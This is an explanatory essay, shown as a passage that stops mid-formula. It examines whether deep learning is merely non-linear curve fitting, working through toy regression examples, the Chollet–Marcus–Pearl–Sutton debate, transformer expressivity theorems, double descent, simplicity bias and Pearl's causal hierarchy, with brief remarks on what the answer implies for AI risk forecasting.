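# Whether Non-Linear Regression at Scale Can Produce Highly Capable AI, and What the Answer Means for Risk

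## What it means to call deep learning curve fitting

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's prominent artificial intelligence, including the language models in chatbots and coding assistants. Engineers write down a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer tunes them so that the function's outputs match a large collection of examples as closely as possible. Statisticians call this regression and have done it for two centuries, usually with far smaller functions. Deep learning is non-linear regression because the output of its unusually flexible function is not simply a weighted sum of the inputs.

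Curve fitting is an informal name for regression. People who call deep learning "just curve fitting" mean that a system made this way has learned nothing deep, and that more data and bigger computers will not make it highly capable (here, able to match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work). Others think that curve fitting at a large enough scale is sufficient, or nearly sufficient, to produce such a system. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "just curve fitting" combines several different claims.

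### From a line to a network

Suppose that when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3, y is 1, 3, 4 and 6. A straight line y = ax + b has two parameters, the slope a and the height b at x = 0. The usual way to compare lines is by their mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and observed values. Any number that measures how badly a model's predictions miss the data is called a loss. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through the first two points and overshoots the other two by 1 each, so its loss is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The line with the lowest loss is y = 1.6x + 1.1, which doesn't pass exactly through any of the points but has a loss of only 0.05.

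For a straight line, algebra gives the best parameters directly. No such formula exists for a large network, so engineers use gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. At y = 2x + 1, the loss rises at a rate of 2.5 as the slope increases and at a rate of 1 as the height increases. Subtracting one tenth of each rate lowers the slope to 1.75 and the height to 0.9, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.08. More steps bring the line close to the best one. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that nothing in this procedure is special to deep learning. Deep learning differs from simpler curve fitting in the function being fitted.

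A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ to the result:

x₁ = σ(W₁x₀ + b₁), x₂ = σ(W₂x₁ + b₂), and so on to the output.

The weights and constants are the parameters. Without σ the whole stack would collapse into one weighted sum plus a constant, and extra layers would add nothing. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Networks that predict a quantity usually omit σ in the last layer. Three such units are enough for the four points above:

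f(x) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

This function passes through every point, so its loss is zero. Between 0 and 3, its graph has slope 2 until x = 1, slope 1 until x = 2, and then slope 2 again. Every ReLU network with one input likewise produces straight segments joined at kinks. With many inputs, it produces flat patches joined along creases, and the network is a linear function within each patch. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a small network on 262,144 sample points to reproduce a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater, and the result looks like the same landscape made of flat facets. He concludes that "taken literally, neural networks really are sophisticated curve fitters". The networks in current language models also multiply parts of their input by one another, so their surfaces are not strictly flat-sided, but they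 are still fitted surfaces.

Even in the toy example, two models that agree within the range of the training data can disagree outside it. The straight line and the network's bent line both predict 3.5 at x = 1.5. At x = 10 the straight line predicts 17.1 and the network predicts 20, and at x = −5 their predictions are far apart. The four points are not enough to determine which is right. Interpolation is prediction inside the range of the training data, extrapolation is prediction outside it, and generalisation is good prediction on any case that was not in the training data.

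### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Textbooks often call predicting categories, such as tokens, "classification" and reserve "regression" for predicting quantities. The distinction isn't strict, since the simplest method for predicting categories is called logistic regression, and "regression" covers both here.

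Given the text "The barometer fell because of the", a language model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "storm", "weather" and "cat", the scores might be 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to each one, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by the total, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, the one that actually comes next. If that is "storm", the loss is about 0.41, and if it is "cat", the loss is about 2.41. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to raise the true token's score and lower the others, pushing each score in proportion to the gap between the token's predicted probability and its target, which is 1 for the true token and 0 for the rest. These gaps guide the adjustments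 just as the misses did for the straight line.

The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (Chollet and Watson, 2025) uses the same combination of softmax and logarithmic loss to classify images and to generate text. Text is convenient because the next word is the label, so nobody needs to add one, and a large part of the internet can be used as labeled examples.

### Where the dispute came from

The curve-fitting complaint is older than deep learning. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the neural networks of the time treated learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling", and believed that such modelling would never acquire the systematic rules of human thought. The current round of criticism began about thirty years later, after deep networks had become the dominant method in speech and image recognition.

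In a May 2017 Keras Blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*, François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the software library Keras, described a deep learning model as "just" a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations. In his view such a model achieves only local generalisation, meaning that its outputs stop making sense once inputs differ even slightly from the training data. He argued that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. He also wrote that nobody could train a deep learning model to turn a product description into a program, even with millions of descriptions paired with the corresponding source code. That claim has proved wrong, since writing code from plain-language descriptions is now one of the main uses of language models. Chollet has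 kept his diagnosis nonetheless, and the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* still attributes the failures of language models on unfamiliar problems to limits that are inherent in curve fitting and that scale has not reduced.

A few months after Chollet's essay, the psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar argument in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He described deep learning as a statistical technique for classifying patterns, which works when data are plentiful and the test cases resemble the training cases. He granted that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for anything else, but argued that nobody has either. Some of his evidence came from small alterations to familiar tasks. A system that played the video game Breakout well failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. Sixteen programs that answered questions about a passage fell from 75%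 to 36% accuracy on average when researchers inserted a distracting sentence. These findings are fair for the systems of 2017, most of which were tiny by later standards. Marcus also observed that a person can pick up a concept from a verbal definition, such as that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Deep learning lacked any mechanism for this at the time, though the gap began to close within three years.

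Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, made the phrase famous. In a 2018 interview in Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting" and that the field was stuck at the level of associations, the lowest rung of what he calls the ladder of causation. For example, an equation relating storms to barometer readings doesn't show that the storm makes the barometer fall rather than the other way around. People who quote the interview tend to leave out that Pearl also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. His doubts were about the next step, such as a robot scientist that plans its own experiments.

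Pearl has since partly changed his view. In a 2023 interview in Amstat News, he said that the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold for models trained on text, because text may itself contain information about causes. For example, the word "because" in the sentence about the barometer shows which way the causation runs. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post about the interview, quotes him as saying he had to "reconsider my proof" that observational data cannot answer causal questions.

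Two essays take the other side. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but these programs then lost to simpler methods that made better use of ever cheaper computation. He concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. The essay defends these methods in general, though readers often take it as a defence of large language models. Sutton is a pioneer of learning by trial and error, and in 2025 he said that supervised learning, the fitting of labelled examples, does not happen in nature.

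The essayist Gwern made the bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, yet it could follow directions and pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Gwern took this as support for an idea that a few early neural-network researchers had held for decades, that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at an enormous scale. People now usually discuss the scaling hypothesis as the claim that existing methods, given enough computation and data, will yield very general abilities without a fundamentally new idea. Critics dispute both the reading of the evidence and the forecast. Chollet and Watson think that a model that seems to learn from examples in its input is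 fetching a small program it memorised in training.

By 2026 some philosophers were defending the old charge. Rothschild revives associationism, the view that minds learn by gradually strengthening and weakening associations in response to experience, and argues that deep learning refutes the standard objection that such learning is too weak to produce structured thought. He stresses how many problems researchers have recast as prediction from examples. Image generators, for instance, learn to predict the noise added to a picture, and chess programs learn to predict how promising a position is. But he says that these successes also depend on network designs no associationist envisaged, and that deep networks still do not recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them.

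### Four claims in one phrase

People in this debate mean different things by "just curve fitting." It can be a claim about the training objective, namely that training adjusts the system's parameters to reduce prediction error on examples. This is largely true of pretraining, and neither side denies it.

Chollet's argument from continuous transformations concerns the kind of function a network can represent. A network of fixed size maps inputs to outputs in a fixed number of steps, and he holds that most programs cannot be expressed this way, especially those that work through discrete steps such as carrying a digit. Marcus accepts that a network can in principle represent any finite mapping, and doubts only that it will learn the right one from the data available.

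Another claim, about generalisation, is that networks only interpolate. How strong this claim is depends on what counts as "inside" the data, and Freeborn sets out two definitions. The first uses the tightest convex boundary around the training examples. With a hundred or more input dimensions, almost every new case falls outside that boundary, so nearly everything a working network does is extrapolation and the claim is false. The second, which Chollet prefers, uses the thin, folded region that natural images and sentences occupy within the space of all possible inputs. A network that has learned the shape of this region can interpolate along it. On this definition the claim is plausible but less damning, since nobody knows in advance how much of mathematics or engineering lies on the region that existing text marks out. Freeborn thinks both descriptions are probably right. If so, the useful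 question is how far from its training data a model keeps working, which has to be measured.

Pearl originally objected that a fitted model contains information about correlations but not about causes. Such a model could generalise very well to new cases of the same kind and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone intervened.

The truth about the training objective settles none of the rest. Two networks have the same loss if they return the same answers on the training examples, even if one has stored ten thousand sums and the other carries digits like a schoolchild. Gwern's essay suggests why scale might favour the second. While examples are few, a lookup table takes up less of the network than a procedure for addition, but no table can keep pace with all the arithmetic on the internet, and beyond some point the simplest model that predicts the data is one that adds. Freeborn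 makes a related point with description lengths. Let L(D) be the length of the data written out in full, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D|H) the length of what remains to be specified once one has the hypothesis. A learner has achieved genuine compression if

L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D),

which a lookup table never achieves. Compression alone is not enough, he adds, because a model can also compress by seizing on a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, that happens to go with the right answer in one dataset.

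Chollet and Watson draw the opposite conclusion from the same sums. They report that a network trained on hundreds of thousands of additions becomes very accurate but never perfect, and they take this to show that it interpolates between memorized cases. The word "fitting" doesn't settle which account is right, since Kepler's ellipses, which Freeborn offers as a case of real understanding, also fitted Tycho Brahe's measurements. Deciding between the accounts requires testing the networks or looking inside them.

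### Today's systems, and the bearing on risk

The systems under debate have also changed since 2018. A base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained, is now just the first stage of a product. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts and makes successful ones more likely. Rothschild finds prediction from examples in this method too. The finished model writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before its answer, and usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated calls. The chain of thought matters for the objection about fixed functions. The parameters stay frozen, as Chollet and Watson insist, but each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the system can write down a carried digit and use it later, and the length of the computation is no longer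 fixed.

This affects risk in two ways. If existing methods need only more computation and data, the arrival of highly capable systems depends mostly on budgets, chips and text, which outsiders can at least try to track. If an idea is missing, their arrival depends on when somebody has it, which is much harder to forecast. Gwern complained in 2020 that AI researchers would make the same public statements about risk whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false. The answer also affects how systems are likely to fail. Freeborn warns that models which predict well only near their training data may fail catastrophically in new settings, while a model that has captured the workings of its subject would remain competent there, which could be good or bad. A system that only interpolates would still be dangerous, since much dangerous knowledge lies within the range of what people have already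 written.

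## What mathematics says about large fitted functions

Two old mathematical arguments against curve fitting do not hold in general. One is that a fitted function cannot carry out the step-by-step procedures that reasoning requires. The other is that a function with more parameters than data points will memorise the data and fail on new cases. The harder problem is whether training on real data finds the good functions that exist.

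### What a network can represent

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved versions of what is now the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0. Then some network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output),

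g(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

stays within ε of f(x) everywhere in the region. Cybenko's σ was an S-shaped curve, but later proofs cover ReLU and every other continuous function that isn't a polynomial.

This is easy to believe with one input. Each ReLU unit adds a kink to the graph, and enough short straight segments can follow any continuous curve. If the curve is never steeper than 1, segments of width h stay within h/2 of it, so a tolerance of 0.01 between x = 0 and x = 1 takes 50 segments. But with ten inputs, fifty divisions along each make about 10¹⁷ patches, and the theorem puts no useful limit on N.

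Adding layers can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. The function T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy of T doubles the number of straight segments in the graph. Twenty copies in a row use 40 units and produce 2²⁰ segments, while a network with one hidden layer needs a unit for every kink, or over a million units. Telgarsky (2016) built general theorems on this kind of example in *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks*.

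The theorem also takes f as given. In practice f is unknown, and we have only a finite set of examples that many different networks match. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that approximation theory comes before any consideration of training. It therefore gives no reason to think that gradient descent will reach the right parameters. The guarantee also holds only within the region. Polynomials are universal approximators too, as Weierstrass proved in 1885, so universal approximation alone is no reason to expect that a large enough network could write software.

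### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates all the lists in parallel, layer after layer. In each layer, an operation called attention takes a weighted average of information from other tokens and adds it to a token's list, with larger weights where the lists match better. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer text requires more parallel computation but the same number of sequential steps.

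*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. It assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to specify any position in the text. Under this assumption, circuits from a class called TC⁰ can reproduce anything the transformer computes in one pass. Each gate in these circuits checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are on. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the longest chain of gates from input to output must stay the same length however long the input is.

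Circuits like this can multiply, divide and sort, but they seem to be bad at problems in which each step depends on the one before. One example is working out where five different objects hidden under five cups end up after a long list of swaps. This is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. Under a similar assumption, transformers can't solve systems of linear equations in one pass either. Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any equally parallel design would have the same weakness. That would be a problem for the scaling hypothesis, because parallelism makes training at a massive scale practical.

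This theorem is a weaker argument against language models than it looks. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even proved TC⁰ to be smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* how long an input has to be before the limit matters for problems like the cups, which need only a fixed number of states. A network with 32 layers can handle strings of up to 107 symbols in a single pass, and one with 80 layers can handle up to 440,000. These figures assume suitable parameters, which training may not find.

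### What it can compute by writing things down

The 2022 theorem doesn't apply to a model that rereads its own output, as it does when using a chain of thought. In the cup puzzle, such a model can write down the arrangement after every swap, and each arrangement follows from the last by a simple rule.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) generalised this by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. To produce the next token, the transformer must recover the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape. One attention operation adds up the earlier moves to get that position. Another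 finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol it wrote. The rest of the network applies the machine's rule.

If a Turing machine can solve a problem in about t steps, some transformer can solve it by writing t tokens before its answer, because the transformer can simulate one step with each token. A Turing machine can in turn carry out all of the transformer's arithmetic in roughly n² + t² steps, where n is the length of the input. If t is a fixed power of n, then n² + t² also grows no faster than a fixed power of n. So transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. Writing only logarithmically many tokens, or about ten for an input of a thousand, barely extends what a transformer can do in one pass. Writing about as many tokens as the input contains is enough for the cups problem.

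A fitted function that runs repeatedly on its own output can carry out an algorithm, because its parameters only have to encode the rule for one step and repetition carries out the rest. A computer's processor works the same way. It is a fixed circuit of limited depth that runs repeatedly on a changing memory.

None of this makes the computation practical or reliable. Merrill and Sabharwal think polynomially many passes through a large transformer would probably be impractical, and their simulated machine runs without errors. If a model got each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors and no checking, it would finish a thousand-step calculation correctly about 37% of the time.

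Their proof also used an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the best matches, whereas real transformers spread the weight with softmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) removed this assumption by simulating a machine that uses counters instead of a tape, because softmax attention is good at counting. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) points out that this method takes exponentially many steps, and gives a faster construction. The new construction tolerates the coarse rounding of real hardware if the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time. The paper estimates that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens.

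### Whether training finds these procedures

Gradient descent may fail to find suitable parameters even when they exist. Brösamle and Eckstein studied this by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that periodically summarised their progress and continued from the summary solved very hard puzzles reliably. Models of the same size that wrote a single, ever-longer chain failed beyond a certain length. Making the single-chain models larger helped, while doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference.

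A few theorems now cover training itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn by gradient descent to track a changing state by writing out each intermediate result. Some of its tasks resemble the cup puzzle. How well the model handles problems longer than those it trained on depends on the task. On a dial with six positions, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, and a model trained on short problems remains accurate on much longer ones. With the cups, many different shuffles move an object from the second cup to the fourth. This ambiguity spreads the model's attention over irrelevant parts of the input, so it can only solve problems up to a constant factor longer than those it trained on. Each round of further training on its own answers doubles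 the length it can handle.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives a similar result for depth-first search, which follows one route through a network of points until it gets stuck, then backs up and tries another. A two-layer transformer can learn this search and apply it to networks that were not in its training data. This matters for the curve-fitting debate because depth-first search requires keeping track of where it has been and abandoning bad routes, which is closer to planning than following a single chain of deductions is.

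These proofs involve tiny transformers, artificial puzzles and training data that spell out the right steps. Internet text is very different, and Kolaitis and Sengupta regard connecting the formal results to real trained models as a central challenge for the field. The theorems refute the claim that gradient descent can never find an algorithm. Whether it does so in ordinary training is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from studying the internal workings of trained networks.

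### Networks that fit random labels

According to textbook statistics, a network that can represent nearly any function should overfit, meaning that it matches the accidents of its training data and predicts new cases less accurately as a result. Classical theory limits the gap between training error and error on new cases by measuring how flexible the whole family of functions is. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is the family's ability to match random labels. If the family can match them perfectly, the theory puts no limit on the gap.

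*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) found that ordinary networks can fit even random labels. One network had about 1.65 million parameters and was trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, which is 33 parameters for each photograph. With the correct labels, it classified every training photograph correctly and about 86% of new ones, even without the usual precautions against overfitting. The same network also fitted all 50,000 photographs when trained on random labels, but then did no better than chance on new ones.

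This partly supports the critics, because it means that a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence of having learned a pattern. But it also shows that a network able to memorise its data doesn't necessarily do so, since the network had the same capacity in both runs and generalised well in one of them. Researchers have extracted passages that language models memorised word for word, but Freeborn concludes that such memorisation is vanishingly rare relative to the models' overall behaviour.

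### Why error can fall a second time

As a model grows, its error on new cases often falls, rises to a peak when the model is about large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, also occurs in linear regression, where the error has an exact formula.

When there are more parameters than data points, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Suppose the only data point requires w₁ + w₂ = 2. The pairs (2, 0) and (102, −100) both fit, but the minimum-norm solution is (1, 1). Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) reaches the same solution without an explicit penalty on large coefficients, because every step changes both coefficients equally.

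Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2022), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analysed this method for large datasets. In their simplest case, the p input features are independent with variance 1, the squares of the true coefficients sum to r², and the noise has variance σ². Let γ = p/n be the number of parameters per data point. The expected squared error on a new case, leaving out the noise in the case itself, approaches

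σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

With r² and σ² both equal to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters per data point | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

Near γ = 1, barely one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and it needs extreme values to match the noise. With more parameters, many sets fit perfectly, and the smallest one spreads the noise thinly over many coefficients. But n data points give information about only n of the p directions in which the true coefficients could lie, so the fit misses a growing share of the signal as p increases.

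This simple case explains the peak and the second fall, but not why the largest models do best. Its error is 0.11 at 0.1 parameters per data point, but at ten parameters per data point the error is above 1, which is worse than always predicting zero. Bigger models can do better when the extra parameters capture real features that a smaller model leaves out, and Hastie and colleagues derive such cases. They also find that a well-chosen penalty on large coefficients does at least as well as no penalty at every size and removes the peak.

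Language models often have more training tokens than parameters, which puts them on the other side of the peak. GPT-3 trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, most of them only once, and later models have usually had many more. The puzzle of having more parameters than data therefore applies more to deep learning in general than to the systems now at the centre of the debate.

### A preference for simple functions

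Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that random-label fitting and double descent are not peculiar to neural networks, and that older theory already accounts for them. Before seeing any data, give every possible function h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

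where error is the fraction of wrong answers and n is the number of training examples. If it takes k bits to write a function down, its weight can be 2⁻ᵏ, so functions with short descriptions get the best guarantees. The number of parameters appears nowhere.

If a classifier finds a pattern in 50,000 training photographs and compresses to 10,000 bits, then with δ = 0.01 its error on new photographs is at most 26 percentage points above its training error, which is a loose but meaningful guarantee. A network that memorises random labels in ten categories must store about 3.3 bits per label, or 166,000 bits for the whole set. The last term in the formula then exceeds 1, so the formula gives no guarantee about that network's error on new photographs.

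Wilson advises keeping a very flexible family of functions and adding a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit, rather than forbidding complicated ones. Networks seem to have some of this preference built in. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Random parameters repeatedly produced the same simple functions, even though there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions and no feasible sample would contain the same one twice if all were equally likely.

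This seems to be the best general account of why large networks generalise. But a preference for simplicity helps only when the real pattern is simple in the sense that the network favours, and a misleading shortcut can be simpler than the real pattern. The account also does not determine how quickly error falls with scale, which depends on further assumptions about the data.

A simple function can also be nearly impossible to find by gradient descent. Suppose the right answer depends on whether the number of 1s in some secret subset of 100 binary digits is odd. Naming the subset takes only 100 bits, yet *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) showed that gradient descent gets almost no information about which subset is right, because the gradients are nearly the same for all of them. A single pass through a transformer has enough power to compute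 the answer, but writing out intermediate steps can make the procedure easier to learn. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that transformers can learn such problems with a chain of thought.

### Stored examples or learned features

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gave a precise form to the suspicion that networks merely compare new cases with old ones. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and predicts with a weighted sum of similarities,

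f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b,

where K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the new case x is to the stored example xᵢ. The argument starts from a single small step of gradient descent. Training on xᵢ changes the prediction for x in proportion to ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ), which is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the starting prediction plus a contribution from every training example.

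The derivation is correct for very small steps, but it shows less than the title suggests. In an ordinary kernel machine, somebody chooses the similarity measure before training, and the weights aᵢ are the same for every new case. In Domingos's version, the weights depend on the new case, and the similarity measure changes as the network trains. Calling a network a kernel machine is a weak criticism if the network can learn which cases count as similar.

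The similarity measure does stay nearly constant in extremely wide networks under certain settings, where each parameter hardly moves. Theorists call this lazy training. Zhao cautions that a theorem about lazy training may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn features, the internal quantities that make a problem easy. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) computed the fixed kernel for an image network and tested it on the same kind of ten-category photographs that Zhang and colleagues used. The kernel reached 77% accuracy, about 6 percentage points below the corresponding ordinary network.

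The gap can be far larger in theory. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, studied targets that are polynomials of degree p in only r combinations of d inputs. A fixed kernel needs on the order of dᵖ examples, because it cannot concentrate on the relevant combinations. A two-layer network that first learns those combinations needs on the order of d²r + drᵖ, under some conditions on the polynomial. With 1,000 inputs, two relevant combinations and degree 4, that is about a trillion examples for the kernel and two million for the network, ignoring constant factors. So the comparison with stored examples fits best in a regime without this kind of learning, which is one of deep learning's main advantages.

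### Nearly everything is extrapolation

The charge of "mere interpolation" has a similar problem. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a prediction as interpolation only if the new case lies inside the convex boundary of the training data. To be inside it, the case must fall within the range of the training data on every feature. With 100 training examples and one feature, the chance of this is 99/101, or about 98%. With 200 independent features it is (99/101)²⁰⁰, or about 2%, and the chance of falling inside the convex boundary is lower still.

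Balestriero and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi. For data from a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, a new case is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest convex region containing it) only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training examples. At d = 100 this is about 11 trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values. The number isn't much lower for data on a thin curved surface, because it depends on the dimension of the flat space that the surface spans. Balestriero and colleagues also examined the internal representations of trained image networks and found that new images mostly fell outside the convex hull there too.

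Extrapolation in this sense shows little ability, though. A program that copies the label of the nearest stored photograph does it, and so does a network whose answers are nonsense. Chollet's definition is closer to what people are worried about, and no theorem about convex boundaries can settle that worry.

Freeborn describes an experiment in which Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It worked on nearby even numbers and failed on odd ones. In earlier versions of the test, Marcus used binary, in which an odd number can differ from an even one only in its last digit. That digit is 0 in every training example, so "copy the input" and "copy the input, but end with 0" fit the examples equally well. More even numbers would not show which rule is right, just as more passive observation cannot in general settle causal questions, according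 to the causal hierarchy theorem. A person would guess from experience with other tasks that the rule is copying. Marcus's network had no such experience, but a language model gets a great deal of it from pretraining, so the failures of small networks trained on one narrow task are weak evidence about what language models can do.

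## Whether cause and effect can be learned by fitting data

Marcus's network would have needed only a few odd numbers to identify the right rule. Questions about cause and effect are harder, and they raise the strongest theoretical objection to curve fitting. Unlike the objections about computing power, this one applies no matter how large the network is or how many steps it writes down.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

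Pearl's ladder of causation sorts questions into three rungs. The first rung covers association, or how one observation bears on another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is likely to buy floss. The second covers intervention, or what would happen if somebody acted, for example by doubling the price of toothpaste. The third covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient's headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

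*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug for which the answers on the three rungs differ widely. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. High blood pressure occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in nobody else. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest.

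In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. A model fitted to these records would correctly predict that a patient seen taking the drug will probably live. But if doctors gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug looks good because it mostly goes to people who were likely to survive anyway. In Pearl's notation, P(survive | drug) is 0.74 but P(survive | do(drug)) is 0.25. Only about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it, and this counterfactual probability is different from both.

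### Why more data does not help

A smaller example shows why the records alone can't reveal this. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, they always agree, and each value comes up half the time. X might be a coin toss that causes Y to match it, or a hidden coin toss might set both. Either way, half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Now suppose somebody sets X to 1 by hand. If X causes Y, Y will be 1, but if the hidden coin sets Y, it will still be 1 only half the time. A network trained on a billion of these records could predict Y from X perfectly and still have no information about how setting X would affect Y.

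Similarly, experiments can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the patients survive with the drug and half survive without it. The results would be the same whether the drug did nothing or saved everyone who would have died without it and killed everyone who would have lived. But a patient who died untreated would still have died with the drug in the first case, and would have survived in the second.

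The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and Correa proved with Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard, generalises these examples. For almost any set of causal mechanisms, some other set produces exactly the same data on one rung but gives different answers to questions on a higher one. Mechanisms picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception. Data from a lower rung therefore nearly always leave some causal questions open, though not necessarily all. In a 2018 paper, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl argued that this holds "regardless of how big the data" and whatever loss the system minimises.

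The theorem does allow causal conclusions from data combined with assumptions. Suppose an analyst knows that blood pressure affects who gets the drug and that nothing else links prescribing to survival. She can compare patients with the same blood pressure, z, and average over the population:

P(survive | do(drug)) = Σ P(survive | drug, z) · P(z), summing over both values of z.

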